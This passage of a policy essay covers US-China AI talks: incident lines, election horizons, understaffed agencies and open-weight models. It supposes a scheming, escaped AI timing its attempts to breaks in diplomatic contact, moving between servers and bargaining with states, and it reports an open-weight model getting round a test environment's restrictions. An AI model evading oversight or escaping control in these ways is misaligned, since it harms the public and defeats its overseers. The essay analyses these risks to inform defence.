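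In such a crisis, a rogue AI's actions would look most like an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. During the crisis, the officials who could correct that mistake would have stopped meeting.

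With invented figures, suppose that contacts work for 24 months on average, then break down for nine. They are available for

$$\frac{24}{24+9} \approx 0.73$$

or 73 percent of the time, so 27 percent of accidents that occur at random will fall in a break. Shortening the breaks to three months would raise availability to 89 percent. But a scheming AI doesn't have to act at random. It can read the news and wait, in which case nearly all of its attempts could fall in a break, however short the breaks are. The two governments would therefore do well to agree that technical staff will keep answering the incident line when everything else is suspended. Beijing has used silence to show displeasure for decades, so it may refuse, but it would be giving up a smaller gesture than a call between ministers.

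### Elections and short horizons

A government has less reason to keep an agreement if it expects the other side to drop it soon. Suppose that cooperation is worth $b$ a year, that leaving brings a single gain $g$, and that the arrangement has a chance $s$ of surviving each year. Leaving ends the cooperation for good. Staying is better when

$$b(s + s^2 + s^3 + \dots) = \frac{bs}{1-s} > g$$

If cooperation brings a government a benefit $b$ of 1 each period, and leaving brings a one-time gain $g$ of 3, its decision depends on how likely the arrangement is to survive each period. The gain could come from exploiting a rival's notice of an accident, or from resuming a halted training run early. At a 90 percent chance of survival, future cooperation is worth 9, more than the gain, so the government stays. At 70 percent it is worth about 2.3, less than the gain, so the government leaves. The two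 cases differ only in the government's confidence that the arrangement will last, since the danger from AI is the same in both.

American elections affect that confidence. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, when a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China was already pending. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the two countries to retaliate against each other more after the new Congress meets in January. The trade truce also runs out on January 10. Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance is a poor basis for an arrangement that has to work in 2030, because it depends on both men staying in power.

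After a change of government, new officials may not know what their predecessors agreed. An official who has never seen the template for an incident notice and doesn't know the sender could easily mistake a real notice for a hoax. An AI could benefit from this mistake even if it had escaped by accident and didn't know the government had changed.

### Agencies without staff or authority

Career officials could keep an agreement going across elections, but neither government has put the right ones in charge. The Asia Society briefing calls this the "expertise-authority gap", because the people who understand frontier models are often not the ones who can give orders.

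| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI, under voluntary agreements with companies | Several research institutes, with no single official evaluator |
| Deciding on releases | No agency with a settled mandate | The Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
| Leading the talks | The Treasury, with few staff for AI | He Lifeng, who also runs the trade negotiations |
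| Judging threats to security | The National Security Agency and others | The state security and public security ministries |

CAISI has the most expertise in testing, but it has been politically weak. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes rather than an agency, and does no testing of its own. China's foreign ministry can speak at international meetings but cannot direct the regulators, police or army.

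A Chinese warning about escaped agents might reach the US Treasury late on a Saturday. An economist forwards it to CAISI, where an engineer understands it at once but has no power to make a cloud company disconnect its servers. By the time somebody with that power reads it, the agents may have moved. The delay gives the AI time even though both governments want to cooperate. Each government could fix much of this on its own by naming one duty officer who has an engineer in the room and the authority to order a short halt.

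According to the briefing, a layered set of arrangements would take at least one or two years to build. They would cover cybersecurity and biological weapons first, and would extend to loss of control only in the most optimistic case. That order makes diplomatic sense, but it puts loss of control last, even though that problem most needs a working channel.

### What the talks should be for

Officials and researchers disagree about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly and exchange information without bargaining. Each side would describe how it tests models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. The talks would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-weight models. Their precedent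 is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which, as they see it, each president announced a restraint he already thought wise, without making it conditional on the other's.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose more modest measures than some other specialists. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests common red lines, which MacCarthy and Schonander would consider only after smaller steps had gradually restored some trust. An exchange in which neither side gives anything up would probably survive a brief downturn in relations better than a bargain would. But it could not support a coordinated shutdown, because a government that halts its systems needs to know that its rival has halted too.

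The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the September meeting to go further. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that American officials describe the Hugging Face incident in detail, take questions, and ask outright whether China would consider ways to slow development. It also proposes an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The two governments announced a channel and a further meeting, but nothing about slowing development.

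The think tank bases its case on self-interest. China's leaders want above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country would threaten that. They probably think such an AI is more likely to come from a hurried American laboratory than from one of their own, so they should want to know what the US government is doing about that risk. Publishing safety research might be worthwhile even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. However, future AI systems may learn from the same publications how people intend to catch them.

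On September 8, Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If that is his real reason, asking the Chinese whether they would pause has little downside and could change his position. If American leaders would race ahead even with a Chinese promise, asking will at least show that a lack of assurance isn't what prevents a pause.

Others distrust the talks altogether. Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Some American officials also fear a repeat of earlier negotiations on trade and cybersecurity, in which they believe Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won concessions. Remler, who was involved in the Geneva talks, doesn't oppose further talks but wants Washington to enter them with "clear-eyed expectations" and its own interests in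 mind.

The events of November give this view some support. According to American media, Trump put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen, and he told reporters that you don't want to insult China just before you arrive. But Washington tightened some controls that same week, so the talks had not stopped all new restrictions. Theft is a much greater worry in joint testing of models than in a message with the time of an incident and a list of network addresses. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, who presented the American case on loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in spring 2026, answer in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that cooperating against such a danger "is not a concession".

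The three positions fit different measures. Notification needs little more than the exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander describe, and Washington could begin it without settling whether China is trustworthy. A coordinated halt requires talks about pace, and the risk of theft that Blumenthal raises is a serious problem in designing verification. It would be a mistake to delay notification until the two governments agree on the other measures.

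### Who is missing

Governments own few of the systems they are discussing. Companies have the logs, the engineers and the means to stop a model. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the open letter on pacing, and the White House has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information about AI-driven attacks. Engineers at two companies could exchange a technical warning faster than two finance officials could. But a company facing lawsuits may prefer to say nothing, and China Daily's comparison to a club shows how Beijing can view cooperation among American laboratories. Companies should take part in the talks but should not decide alone what counts as an incident.

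Other countries are split between rival groups. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, excluded China. China's own World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members and no major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. An AI looking for unguarded servers could use those in either group. The states that might accept an AI's bargain in Carl Shulman's scenario, such as North Korea, are not in the talks between Washington and Beijing, and an agreement there could make them feel more threatened.

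People who run open-weight models have no representative, and neither government knows who most of them are. In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If a downloaded copy did this on someone's own server, Moonshot could not switch it off. The US government's review of new models exempts Chinese open-weight ones. The Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting exports of the country's most advanced models, though Chinese laboratories say they have felt no pressure to stop releasing their weights. New limits would not remove the copies people already have. If either government included the platforms that distribute these models, the platforms could at least pass on a warning to everyone who has downloaded one.
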